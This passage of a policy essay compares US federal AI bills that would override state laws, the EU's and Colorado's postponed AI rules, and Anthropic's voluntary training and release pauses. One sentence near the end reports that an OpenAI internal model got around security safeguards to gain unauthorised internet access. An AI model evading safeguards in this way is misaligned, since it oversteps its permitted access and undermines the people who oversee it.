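Obernolte and Trahan introduced a much shorter bill, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) narrows the override to disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits of how developers manage them, and reports to governments about serious incidents. States could still enforce general laws, regulate people and businesses that use AI, protect children, and set rules for their own agencies. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's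 office, the override is aimed at closely related laws, such as those on frontier AI in California, New York and Illinois.

The FRONTIER Act drops the three-year limit, so it is not a moratorium. It would replace certain state rules with federal ones until Congress changed the law, with no need for renewal.

Federal duties would depend on a developer's size. Anyone who trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations would have to publish a report when releasing it and tell the government about critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Larger developers would also have to publish a risk plan, follow it, and pay for a yearly audit to check that they did. The largest, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would have to hire a licensed organisation to judge whether their precautions were adequate.

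The bill could leave some developers with no rules of this kind. Its federal duties apply only to developers that have trained very large models, but its bar on state rules protects anyone who builds an AI model. If a smaller model turned out to be dangerous, the bill would not require its developer to disclose how it managed catastrophic risks, and it would stop states from requiring this. A future regulator could not extend the federal duties to smaller models by lowering the computing threshold, because the bill allows the regulator only to raise it.

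The bill could also override state laws before its own requirements take effect. The override has no delayed start date, but larger developers would have a year to publish their risk plans. Regulators would have 180 days to write rules for licensing outside assessors, and the largest developers would have a year from the first suitable licence to hire an assessor. If the first such licence came on the day the rules were due, the assessments might not have to begin until about 18 months after the bill became law.

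How serious that gap was might depend on what the bill means by "new." It bars state laws that impose "new" obligations on developers but does not say what they must be newer than. If the word means imposed after the bill becomes law, existing state laws would stay in force, much as existing taxes did under the grandfather clause in the internet tax law. If it means additional to the federal rules, some existing duties could be barred immediately. Trahan's office evidently expects the bill to affect existing laws, since it names three of them as targets.

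The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce stop a developer from building, releasing or using a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last at most 45 days and a final order at most 90. The Secretary could renew a final order only with a new finding based on the facts at that time. Unlike these pauses, the bill's override of state law would continue by default.

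Regulators would have to review the rules for developers' risk plans every year and the size thresholds every two years. From 2028, Congress would receive a yearly summary of safety incidents. The Government Accountability Office would report every year on whether there were enough outside assessors and whether they were independent of the industry. The Secretary would report twice a year on emergency orders. None of these reports would have to cover the gains or losses from overriding state laws, and Congress would have no deadline to act on them.

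LegiScan's record from September showed no action after the bill went to committee. If Congress does not pass it by the end of its current term in January 2027, the sponsors will have to introduce it again. Congress also has other options. Bullis (2026) reported in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* that members had proposed dozens of bills to regulate or promote AI. Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would override state AI laws, create a duty of care for AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, as Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

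### Anthropic's draft bill

In June 2026, Anthropic urged Congress not to block state AI rules without a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks (Sunil, 2026, *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations*). On October 16, Politico published a confidential bill the company had been circulating to lawmakers.

The draft would override state laws on the same three subjects as the FRONTIER Act but leave child-safety and civil-rights laws alone. Hashim (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

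Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal court to block a model. According to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the risk would have to be foreseeable and imminent, and involve more than $1 billion in damage or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. It would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

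Both bills use similar measures of catastrophe, but they differ on whether a model stays available during a dispute. The FRONTIER Act would let the government stop a model first and defend its decision afterwards, while Anthropic's draft would keep the model available until a judge ruled against it. The judge would owe no deference to the department or to outside evaluators, and would have to consider the harm of blocking the model. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode complained that the draft did not tell judges to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

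Requiring a court order would protect companies from arbitrary decisions, but a slow court could leave a dangerous model in use. Anthropic had reason to want the protection, because in June the government had used export controls to restrict access to one of its models. Bullock thought the restriction might have been justified but criticised the lack of due process.

The two bills also differ on who checks developers. The FRONTIER Act would license outside assessors, while Anthropic's draft would let evaluators certify themselves. Companies could pay their own evaluators but not tie the fee to the outcome. An evaluator that discovered an imminent risk would have 72 hours to notify the Commerce Department. Bullock predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding checks. Hashim thought Anthropic's draft was better than the FRONTIER Act on company security and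 the risks of AI that conducts AI research.

*Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026) described Anthropic, long seen as promoting safety, as now on the defensive. The company called its wording on state laws "not precise enough" and said it would revise it.

| | June 2026 draft | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| State laws overridden | Laws specifically regulating AI development | Developers' duties on catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits and incident reports | The same subjects, plus state suspensions of models |
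| Main exceptions | General laws, activities after deployment | General laws, rules for users, child protection, state agencies' use | Child-safety and civil-rights laws |
| Expiry date | Three years | None | None reported |
| If Congress does nothing | State powers return, main federal duties end | Override and federal duties continue | Override would continue unless the revised text has an expiry date |
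| Main federal duties | Risk plans, disclosure, licensed audits | Similar duties, depending on developer size | Outside evaluation, security measures |
| Main reports | Incident reports, audit reports twice a year | Incident reports within 72 hours, regular reports to Congress | Evaluators' warnings within 72 hours |

### The argument from spaceflight and the internet

Adam Thierer, who criticised the internet tax commission in 2000, became one of the best-known supporters of a pause for AI. His paper *Getting AI Policy Right Through a Learning Period Moratorium* (2024) proposed a "learning period" in which Congress would hold back new AI rules. He wrote it for the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, and cited the pauses on internet taxes and spaceflight safety rules as precedents. He argued that lawmakers knew too little to write good rules, that conflicting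 state laws would burden companies working nationwide, and that existing laws already covered many harms.

The precedents show that Congress can pause rules for a new industry, but neither closely matches the 2025 proposals. The internet tax law restricted only the states' power to tax. States could still regulate online business, and California passed a law on reporting data breaches in 2002, while the moratorium was in force. The tax law also let states keep their existing access taxes at first, whereas the House's AI proposal would have suspended existing laws immediately.

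The spaceflight pause restricts a federal agency, and the same chapter of the U.S. Code lets states adopt stricter launch rules if they are consistent with federal law. The pause covers only the safety of people who have agreed to fly. The 2025 AI bar would have applied even to laws protecting people who had not chosen to deal with an AI system, such as job applicants screened by an employer's AI.

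The precedents are also weak evidence that a pause helps. Nobody has shown that either moratorium caused its industry to grow, and the studies that Congress ordered did little to settle when either should end. The House's AI provision did not require a study of what happened during the pause.

Supporters also overstate the number of state laws when they count bills, most of which never pass. Frazier and Thierer (2025) titled an article *1,000 AI Bills*, but states adopted about 100 AI measures that year, according to the National Conference of State Legislatures. Even 100 measures can burden a small company, though many concern narrow subjects or the government's own use of AI.

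Many critics warned that a temporary bar would become permanent. That happened with internet taxes, and Congress has renewed the spaceflight pause nine times, but the Y2K Act ended on schedule, so the precedents show only that permanence is a risk. Critics who said a moratorium would leave people with no protection exaggerated, because every version spared generally applicable laws, such as those against fraud. But those laws mostly let courts act after harm has occurred, and they do not usually require developers to disclose risks in advance.

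### Whether state laws make a federal law harder to pass

Another argument for acting early is that every state law makes a national agreement harder. Officials have to enforce the law, companies spend money complying with it, and residents come to expect its protection. Members of Congress from that state may then reject any federal law that offers less. Something similar happened in 2022 after a House committee approved a national privacy bill. Speaker Nancy Pelosi objected that it would weaken protections in California, her home state, and the House never voted on it.

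But recent AI legislation also supports the opposite view. If the ten-year bar had passed, states could not have enforced the frontier AI laws that California, New York and Illinois later adopted. Those laws gave Congress a model. Bullock found that the June draft copied some of its disclosure requirements almost word for word from California's law. The state laws also made a federal law more attractive to companies, because it could replace several sets of state rules with one. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, Jay Obernolte's office presented a uniform standard as a way "to prevent a patchwork of state regulations".

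State laws also produced some of the experience that a learning period is supposed to provide. California requires large developers to publish a safety framework, but Bullock reports that the AI company xAI complied with a short and general document. The law's weakness was easy to see once companies had to follow it. The June draft addressed it by letting federal officials set a minimum quality for these documents.

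State laws are most likely to block a federal agreement when Congress tries to override many of them and offers little in return. Bullock expected most AI safety advocates to support or accept a law that replaced state rules on frontier AI with strong federal rules on the same subjects. The FRONTIER Act came closer to doing this than the June draft did. He also worried that a federal law might be so hard to amend that its 2026 rules would stay in force after AI had become more dangerous.

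### How long three years is in AI

In June 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged Congress to require transparency from AI companies instead of freezing state rules for a decade, as CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency* reported. He argued that nobody could sensibly set policy for ten years when AI could fundamentally change the world within two.

Results on FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, show how much AI can improve within the proposed terms. In July 2025, when the benchmark's hardest tier was launched and the Senate rejected the ten-year bar, the best AI score on that tier was about 5%. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a revised version, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Those 14 months are less than half of a three-year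 term and about an eighth of the ten years the House had chosen.

The change in scores was large enough to undermine any judgement that depended on AI being poor at advanced mathematics, although the revision means the two scores are not perfectly comparable and a mathematics test does not measure danger. Legislators who chose a three-year term in July 2025 would have had to predict the effects of systems far more capable than any they could examine.

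Supporters of a pause can answer that fast progress makes rules obsolete too. A state that wrote detailed safety tests in 2025 might have required companies to look for the wrong weaknesses in 2026. The FRONTIER Act's computing threshold of 10²⁶ operations could also become outdated. It could miss dangerous models if developers find ways to train powerful models with less computing power, and it could cover many harmless ones if large training runs become routine.

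This is a good reason to avoid fixed technical requirements, but not to prefer a long pause on all state rules, because some duties go out of date more slowly. Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted*, a commentator's proposed text for a federal AI law, would require frontier developers to evaluate and reduce risks themselves and tell the public how they do it. A company could then change its tests as its models improved, without waiting for a new law.

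A shorter pause would let legislators reconsider sooner, but it might end before they had much evidence. Under the FRONTIER Act, for example, mandatory assessments of the largest developers could start 18 months after the bill became law. If the bill expired after three years, Congress would have at most about 18 months of results when it decided whether to renew it, and less if it decided before the deadline.

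The length of a term matters less if regulators can update the rules. The FRONTIER Act would give them some of that power but would not let them lower the computing threshold. Anthropic's draft would not let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or for safe models. Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on AI auditing, argued that if Congress overrides state safety laws, it should at least create a federal system that can change as the technology does.

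## AI pauses that took effect: postponed laws and delayed models

While Congress argued over bills to override state AI laws, the European Union and Colorado postponed AI laws they had already passed. Companies had never had to follow the postponed duties, so nobody lost an existing protection. Some AI developers also delayed their own models.

### The EU's high-risk rules

The EU's AI Act entered into force on August 1, 2024, but its requirements take effect in stages. The strictest apply to "high-risk" systems, whose errors could seriously harm people's health, safety or rights. Developers of these systems must manage risks, keep technical records and make sure people can oversee the system. According to the National Law Review, high-risk uses include hiring, education, credit checks and policing.

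In 2026 the EU changed the dates for these duties through a law known as the digital omnibus on AI.

| High-risk systems | Original start | New start | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems, such as software for hiring | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 | 16 months |
| AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 | 12 months |

The main reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. The Act states its requirements in general terms, such as an "appropriate" level of accuracy. A company that follows an official European standard can presume that it complies. Without a standard, it has to decide for itself what is appropriate and risk a regulator disagreeing. The European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, missed their 2025 deadline for writing them. The European Commission then missed its February 2026 deadline for guidance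 on which systems count as high-risk, and several member states were late in naming the authorities that would enforce the rules.

The Commission originally proposed to tie the start date to this preparation. As CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI* explains, the duties for stand-alone systems would have begun six months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other suitable guidance were available, and the duties for AI in products 12 months after. If the Commission had not confirmed this by June 2027 for stand-alone systems, or August 2027 for products, the duties would have started anyway on the dates in the table.

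The European Parliament and national governments dropped the readiness test and made those final dates fixed, the trade body Leaseurope reported. Companies no longer have to guess when the Commission will act, but finishing the standards early can no longer bring the duties forward. A fixed date also does not make the standards bodies work faster. If the standards are late again, the duties will start without them unless legislators pass another delay.

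Legislators have shown that they will postpone duties at the last minute. Ministers approved the omnibus on June 29, 2026, and the EU published it on July 24, nine days before the first duties were due to start, according to the law firm Garrigues. Companies that had prepared for August gained little from being on time. Some may therefore wait in 2027 to see whether the date moves again, and being unprepared would give them a reason to ask for more time.

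### Who objected, and what else changed

In November 2025 more than a hundred campaign groups and trade unions urged the Commission to abandon its wider plans to loosen digital laws, which they saw as an attack on people's rights. Clancy (2026) reported in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* that banks welcomed the extra time, although from August they still had to tell customers when they were dealing with a chatbot.

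The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo, who thinks the Act regulates too much and sets overly demanding requirements for high-risk systems, criticised the omnibus from the opposite side. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026), she called the changes "more cosmetic than real" and wrote that the EU had only given itself more time.

The omnibus changed more than the dates. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes a clearer legal basis for using personal data to detect bias, and more enforcement powers for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises the Act. ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation* adds that smaller organisations got simpler obligations. Legislators also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. Those bans took effect on December 2, 2026, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS.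 The EU tightened some rules while it postponed others, and kept the main duties for high-risk systems.

The delay also lets more systems qualify for the Act's grandfather clause, which generally exempts a high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin, unless its developer later makes significant changes to the design. A company that sells hiring software therefore has 16 more months to launch products that may never have to comply. Systems intended for public authorities lose this exemption in 2030.

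As of December 2026, the amended Act is in force, but no company has to meet the high-risk duties yet. The European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline gives 2028 as the expected year for the law to take full effect.

### Colorado's law, postponed and then replaced

Colorado passed its AI law, Senate Bill 24-205, in May 2024, with an effective date of February 1, 2026. The law would have required developers and businesses to take reasonable care to prevent AI from discriminating in important decisions, such as those about jobs, loans and housing. Businesses would have had to set up a risk-management programme, assess their systems every year and offer people a way to appeal. Governor Jared Polis signed the bill with reservations and asked legislators to improve it before it took effect.

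Colorado legislators failed to agree on changes to the state's AI law in their regular 2025 session. That August, Governor Jared Polis called a special session, mainly about the state budget. The law's sponsor, Senator Robert Rodriguez, tried to rewrite it, but talks broke down over how to divide liability between AI developers and the businesses that use their systems. Legislators changed only the start date, to June 30, 2026. Consumer advocates had wanted the protections to begin as scheduled, while technology companies had wanted larger changes to the law or a longer delay.

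Missing standards were a smaller problem in Colorado than in Europe. The law let companies build their risk programmes on existing frameworks, including one from the US government's standards institute. It allowed but did not require the attorney general to write rules. Colorado needed a political agreement, and the 2025 delay did not require anyone to produce one. But the new date fell after the 2026 regular session, so legislators had another chance to negotiate before the law took effect.

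In May 2026 they replaced the 2024 law with Senate Bill 26-189, which is due to apply from January 1, 2027. The new law drops the general duty to prevent discrimination, the risk programmes and the yearly assessments. It focuses on telling people when an automated system plays a material part in a decision about them, explaining unfavourable decisions, and letting people correct their data and ask for a human review.

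Colorado's businesses gained 11 months in all, and the most demanding duties were removed before anyone had to follow them. Legislators therefore learned little from the delay about whether those duties would have worked. In California, by contrast, legislators could see a weakness in the frontier AI law once companies had to follow it.

### Anthropic's pauses

Developers can also delay their own work when no law requires it, as molecular biologists did in 1974. Dario Amodei of Anthropic described several such delays in his November 30, 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026).

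| What Anthropic paused | Purpose | What ends the pause |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of its next model, from November to at least January | Better security and alignment | Anthropic is satisfied with its progress |
| General release of new frontier models | Better detection of misuse | Misuse filters meet Anthropic's standard |
| Use of each new frontier model in research on making AI more capable | A trial speed limit on AI that improves AI | 14 days pass |

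Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a vast amount of data. It produces the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without its developer's safeguards, so developers have a practical reason to improve security before pretraining starts, while there are no weights to steal. Alignment means getting a model to act as its developers and users intend.

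*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that no safety or security incident had prompted the training delay. Anthropic wanted a higher standard than it had at the time. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company is moving more than 100 technical employees from the teams that build its models to alignment, security and related work, after moving dozens in earlier months. The training delay therefore came with people assigned to use the time, which neither the EU's fixed dates nor Colorado's 2025 postponement ensured.

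The pause on releases is a separate measure, although some news reports treated the two as one. Anthropic found that its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect attempts to use a model for harm, were not good enough for more capable models. It set no date for releases to resume. Johnson (2026) reported in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that the company also limited its employees' use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its controls. Models already on sale were unaffected.

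Anthropic's releases stay on hold until the company acts, but training is due to begin in January unless it extends the delay. Amodei said the company could do so "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". Anthropic has not published a threshold that outsiders could use to judge that progress.

According to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026), the 14-day wait applies to each new model that "advances the frontier". It is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors. Amodei wants a law that would start with a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days, so Anthropic is testing a much shorter version of its own proposal.

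### Who can check

Anthropic has given outside evaluators, including METR, SecureBio and Accenture, what Johnson describes as "employee-like access" to its models. Evaluators with enough access to internal records could find out whether a large training run had started or whether researchers had used a new model too early.

METR has already published findings that were awkward for Anthropic, which was promising to slow down. After reviewing the company's internal data and interviewing its staff, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. It attributed much of the increase to help from AI, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Associated Press, via ABC News, 2026).

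But access does not give evaluators the power to stop a training run. Karpf (2026) had made this objection in September in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, after Amodei's first essay on the subject. Amodei had compared METR's monitoring to bank supervision, and Karpf answered that bank regulators are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. Anthropic's evaluators have no such backing, and the company can end its pauses when it likes because it adopted them voluntarily.

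Outsiders also can't easily know what Anthropic would have done without the delay. One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company might have just finished pretraining other models and be planning to spend the time on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a sham after such a public promise. Evaluators could test the suspicion by comparing Anthropic's earlier training schedule with its actual use of computing power, but confirming that the run began in January would not be enough.

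### How much time the pauses buy

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated the effect of the six-week training delay in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026). The group's model projects that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, about 5% to 7% of the six weeks. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

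The effect is small because Anthropic's researchers can still run smaller experiments, improve their training methods and use existing models to help them. Amodei acknowledged that this research would make up some of the lost time, though "far from all" of it.

| Measure | Delay until AI can fully automate AI research | Delay until AI can automate nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
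| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These medians assume that developers apply the wait the whole time AI is increasingly speeding up its own development. The wait has more effect than the training delay because it recurs. If researchers had to wait 14 days before using each new model to help build the next, the waits for two successive models could total four weeks. Anthropic has adopted its wait only as an experiment, so the first row shows what could happen if the company kept to it.

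All these figures come from a model of events that have not happened, and Lifland stresses that the estimates for the longer wait are highly uncertain. The AI Futures Project also favours a much longer slowdown, so it has a reason to emphasise how little a short one achieves. But the difference between six weeks and a few days follows from Anthropic's own admission that most of its research did not stop.

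Amodei's stated aims were better security and alignment for the next model. Delaying dangerous AI by two or three days would be a small benefit on its own, but the number of days does not measure progress on those aims. If the extra work prevented a theft of the weights, it could be far more valuable than the forecast suggests. Anthropic has not yet reported what the work achieved.

### The case for delay and the competitive objection

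The September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that AI is improving very fast and that development should slow down so that work on preventing harm can keep up. Amodei calls stopping altogether "both infeasible and undesirable" because AI has great benefits and authoritarian states might build it first.

He also hopes that other companies will copy Anthropic's precautions, which he calls a "race to the top". He asks recruits who admire one of Anthropic's safety practices to mention it to the companies they turned down, and he reports that those companies then take more interest in it. Even a short delay could then be useful beyond Anthropic if rivals adopted one too.

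The main objection is that rivals may overtake a company that waits. Anthropic has made this argument itself. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026) quotes the company secondhand as saying that a pause by one laboratory "would change who the front-runner is" without bringing about the wider deliberation it thought was missing. If the new leader were less careful, the pause could increase the danger.

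Roger Dearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, illustrated the reasoning with invented numbers. If AI has an 80% chance of turning out well when Anthropic develops it quickly, but only a 60% chance when a rival does, Anthropic would lower the chance of a good outcome by stopping alone. The argument depends on the gap between the two numbers, which nobody has measured. Any company that thinks it is more careful than its competitors could use the same reasoning to justify continuing.

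A six-week delay is also much less than a stop. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead. But if research continues and the AI Futures Project's estimate is roughly right, Anthropic will lose much less than six weeks of technical progress. The delay may hurt Anthropic more commercially, because customers might wait longer for the next model and could buy from a competitor meanwhile.

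Investors did not seem alarmed. ABC News reported that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. This is weak evidence that the delay cost Anthropic little, since the shares had been trading for less than two weeks. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) also reported rumours that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption.

Anthropic was not the only company to slow down. Lotz reported that OpenAI had delayed training its most powerful models in September, after one of its internal models got around security safeguards to gain unauthorised access to the internet. Because an incident caused that delay, it does not show that companies copy one another's precautions. On the day Amodei's essay appeared, OpenAI's leaders published one proposing shared safety standards and limits on how intelligent AI should become, but these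 proposals did not commit any other company to wait.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, doubts that the race to the top does more good than harm. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he argues that Anthropic leads its rivals to race towards both better safety practices and superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He considers even Anthropic's safety practices badly inadequate, so he would not expect copying them to make up for the faster development.

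Lifland disagrees with Amodei mainly about how much time safety requires. Amodei thinks careful choices can make the risks "very small". Lifland expects this to require many years of slower development, far longer than the US lead over China, and therefore probably an international agreement. He would have the United States pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate one. If China refused, he would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing its lead.
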